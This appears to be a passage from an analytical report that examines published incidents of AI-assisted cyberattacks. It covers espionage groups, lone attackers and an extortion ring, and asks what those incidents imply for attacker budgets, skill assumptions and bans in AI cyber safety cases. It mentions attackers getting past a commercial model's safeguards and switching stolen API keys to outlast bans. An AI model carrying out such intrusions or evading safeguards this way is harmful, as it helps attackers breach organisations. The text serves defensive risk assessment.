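A weak attacker can also pass the benefit of AI on to other attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. The buyers didn't need to use a model themselves, so a count of the AI developer's users would leave them out.

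### Missing budgets and durations

Two cases from October 2026 add details that the others lack. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* gives a cost estimate, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes a group that was active before it used AI heavily.

| Case | Skill | Money spent | Duration | The model's part | Damage |
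|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | High, with state backing | Not reported | Not reported | 80 to 90% of tactical work | A handful of intrusions among roughly 30 targets |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | High, with links to a state | Not reported | Not reported | Used at every stage, share not reported | Mail from at least 8 organisations and more than 300,000 identity records stolen |
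| GTG-50029, lone activist | Not reported | Not reported | About a month | Research, tool building and checking of findings, share not reported | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |
| Amazon's firewall case | Low to medium | Not reported | 39 days | Planning and help with break-ins, share not reported | More than 600 devices breached, passwords stolen |
| Attacker on 14 companies | Low | Not reported | Not reported | Much of the technical work | 14 companies breached |
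| Chinese-speaking hacker | Not reported | About $5,000 in tokens | About three weeks, as of mid-October | Nearly all the work | More than 100 companies' sites breached, data theft not established |
| Korean extortion group | Self-taught leader with experience of security testing | Not reported | About 13 months | Not reported | 8.2 million records stolen from some 90 organisations |

Only one of the seven cases has a reported cost. Four have a reported duration, but each duration covers a whole campaign against many targets, while a safeguard requirement limits the time for one attempt. The Chinese-speaking hacker's case is again the exception, since Reuters reports that a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours.

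Incident reports therefore cannot yet show whether $1,000 or $30,000 is the right limit for an attacker. The hacker's $5,000 lies between the two and doesn't support either. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated the cost at about $50 per successful break-in. At that rate, $1,000 would have paid for about 20 break-ins. His estimate covers only the AI computation, and the hacker may have had much more money than they spent.

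The case also doesn't test those limits because this hacker targeted e-commerce sites, while the cyberattack template concerns critical national infrastructure. One victim, the appliance company SharkNinja, told Reuters that the breached site carried only product support information. To choose between the two budgets, a developer would need records of people who attempted large-scale harm, including those who failed because they ran out of money.

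Stolen computing makes a budget limit harder to interpret. Customers access AI models with keys, which work like passwords, and the key's owner is billed for any use. Anthropic says the lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and that suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. An attacker with $800 could therefore use far more than $800 worth of computation. A red team that stops at $1,000 of computation will underestimate this attacker.

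Account bans may also delay such an attacker less than a safety case assumes. The activity appears under the key owner's name, and an attacker with more stolen keys can switch to another when the developer blocks one. A developer that counts bans as delays to the attacker, as Clymer and colleagues do, should measure how long it takes to obtain another key.

### Who gets into the reports

An AI developer sees only what people do with its own models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run an autonomous hacking campaign. Anthropic's records would not include that campaign. The hacker in the Reuters case seems to have combined DeepSeek with Claude Code, so Anthropic could see only part of what that hacker did.

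A developer also doesn't catch everyone who misuses its model, and the people it misses may differ from those it finds. Outside researchers depend even more on luck. The man who attacked 14 companies was discovered because he ran his agents on somebody else's server. According to Help Net Security, the owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded his working files and gave them to the researchers. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious operations because their owners had left their AI software exposed on the internet. Discoveries like these miss careful attackers, and skilled attackers are probably more careful on average.

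Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Suppose 1,000 weak attackers and 50 strong groups misuse a model. The developer catches 300 weak attackers and 10 strong groups, and publishes the four most striking cases from each category. Readers would see four of each, although weak attackers were 20 times as common. They would also see only the most successful weak attackers, and might conclude that the model helps most weak attackers as much as it helped those four.

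The choice of striking cases matters less in a larger sample. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. When they took technical skill out of the score and compared it with the rest, the correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for about 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

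This is evidence that skill isn't a good guide to how dangerous a model's user is. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably excluded people who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up. Excluding them would make unskilled users look more dangerous than they are, and could weaken the correlation. The score also measures how concerning a case is, which may differ from how much damage the attacker did.

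Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They also saw more attackers of low and medium skill using models during live break-ins instead of only to prepare. They acknowledge that part of the rise may reflect the company getting better at recognising serious misuse rather than a change in how attackers behaved.

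### What the attackers would have done without AI

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. An incident report can describe the harm an attacker did with AI, but the harm the attacker would have done without it is usually a guess. For example, the logs of the attack on 14 companies don't show how many the attacker could have breached without the model. If the answer is two, the model added 12, but if it is ten, the model added four.

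Anthropic judges that several of its cases would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge even a year earlier. Its investigators have seen more of these operations than almost anyone else, so their opinion deserves weight. But specialists overestimated the models' help in the laboratory trial, and a real incident has no comparison group to check such a judgment against.

The Korean case comes closest to a comparison. Police arrested seven people accused of hacking some 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026. The suspects allegedly demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of the organisations. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the alleged leader began using generative AI extensively in August, which greatly expanded the operation.

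He had apparently been hacking for most of a year by then, so he didn't need to use AI heavily to break in. The model seems to have increased his output, but it is unclear by how much because the newspaper doesn't give the number of victims before and after August. Some of the increase could also have come from another year's practice, or from an accomplice who recruited people to phone the victims and press them to pay. He wasn't a complete beginner, since he had taught himself hacking and had worked in security testing. A developer that divides attackers into novices and experts would have trouble classifying him.

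### Skilled attackers benefit too

The espionage cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that only low-resource attackers gain. Heavy use doesn't prove a benefit, but a state-backed group that uses Claude leaves records of its operation with an American company, and it presumably takes that risk because it expects to gain something. GTG-1002 could give Claude hours of work and spend minutes checking it, which would let the same staff pursue more targets.

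Anthropic reports a different advantage for the Russian group, which used AI to replace tools that security products had begun to detect. Replacing tools used to slow such groups down. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new defences faster than defenders can put them in place.

The operators of a third espionage operation, GTG-10007, were more skilled than novices, but no one has shown that they were among a leading state's best specialists. Anthropic identified two of the Chinese-speaking operators as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated projects produced more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

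Human skill still mattered in these attacks. In the DeepSeek campaign, the AI agent searched for targets and started attacks by itself, but Unit 42 traced the confirmed impact to manual work. The attacker Amazon reported gave up on well-defended targets, and Anthropic confirmed intrusions at only a small share of GTG-1002's targets. People with little skill seem to have gained the ability to attack many poorly protected organisations, while the espionage groups saved labour on targets they were already equipped to pursue.

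Anthropic goes further and says that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state-sponsored groups and smaller criminal ones, but its own cases don't quite support that. The lone activist and the Russian group both ran large campaigns with AI. But the Russian group maintained a collection of custom tools and targeted ministries, embassies and military suppliers, and nobody has shown that the activist could have done the same.

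The reports don't show which kind of attacker gained more, because they don't give the total number of attackers or what each would have achieved without the model. But they are evidence against leaving strong groups out of a cyber safety case on the assumption that such groups have no use for the model. GTG-1002 used a commercial AI service and got past its safeguards for long enough to break into several organisations. A developer that defined its attacker as a novice with $1,000 could have met its own requirement and still failed to stop that campaign.
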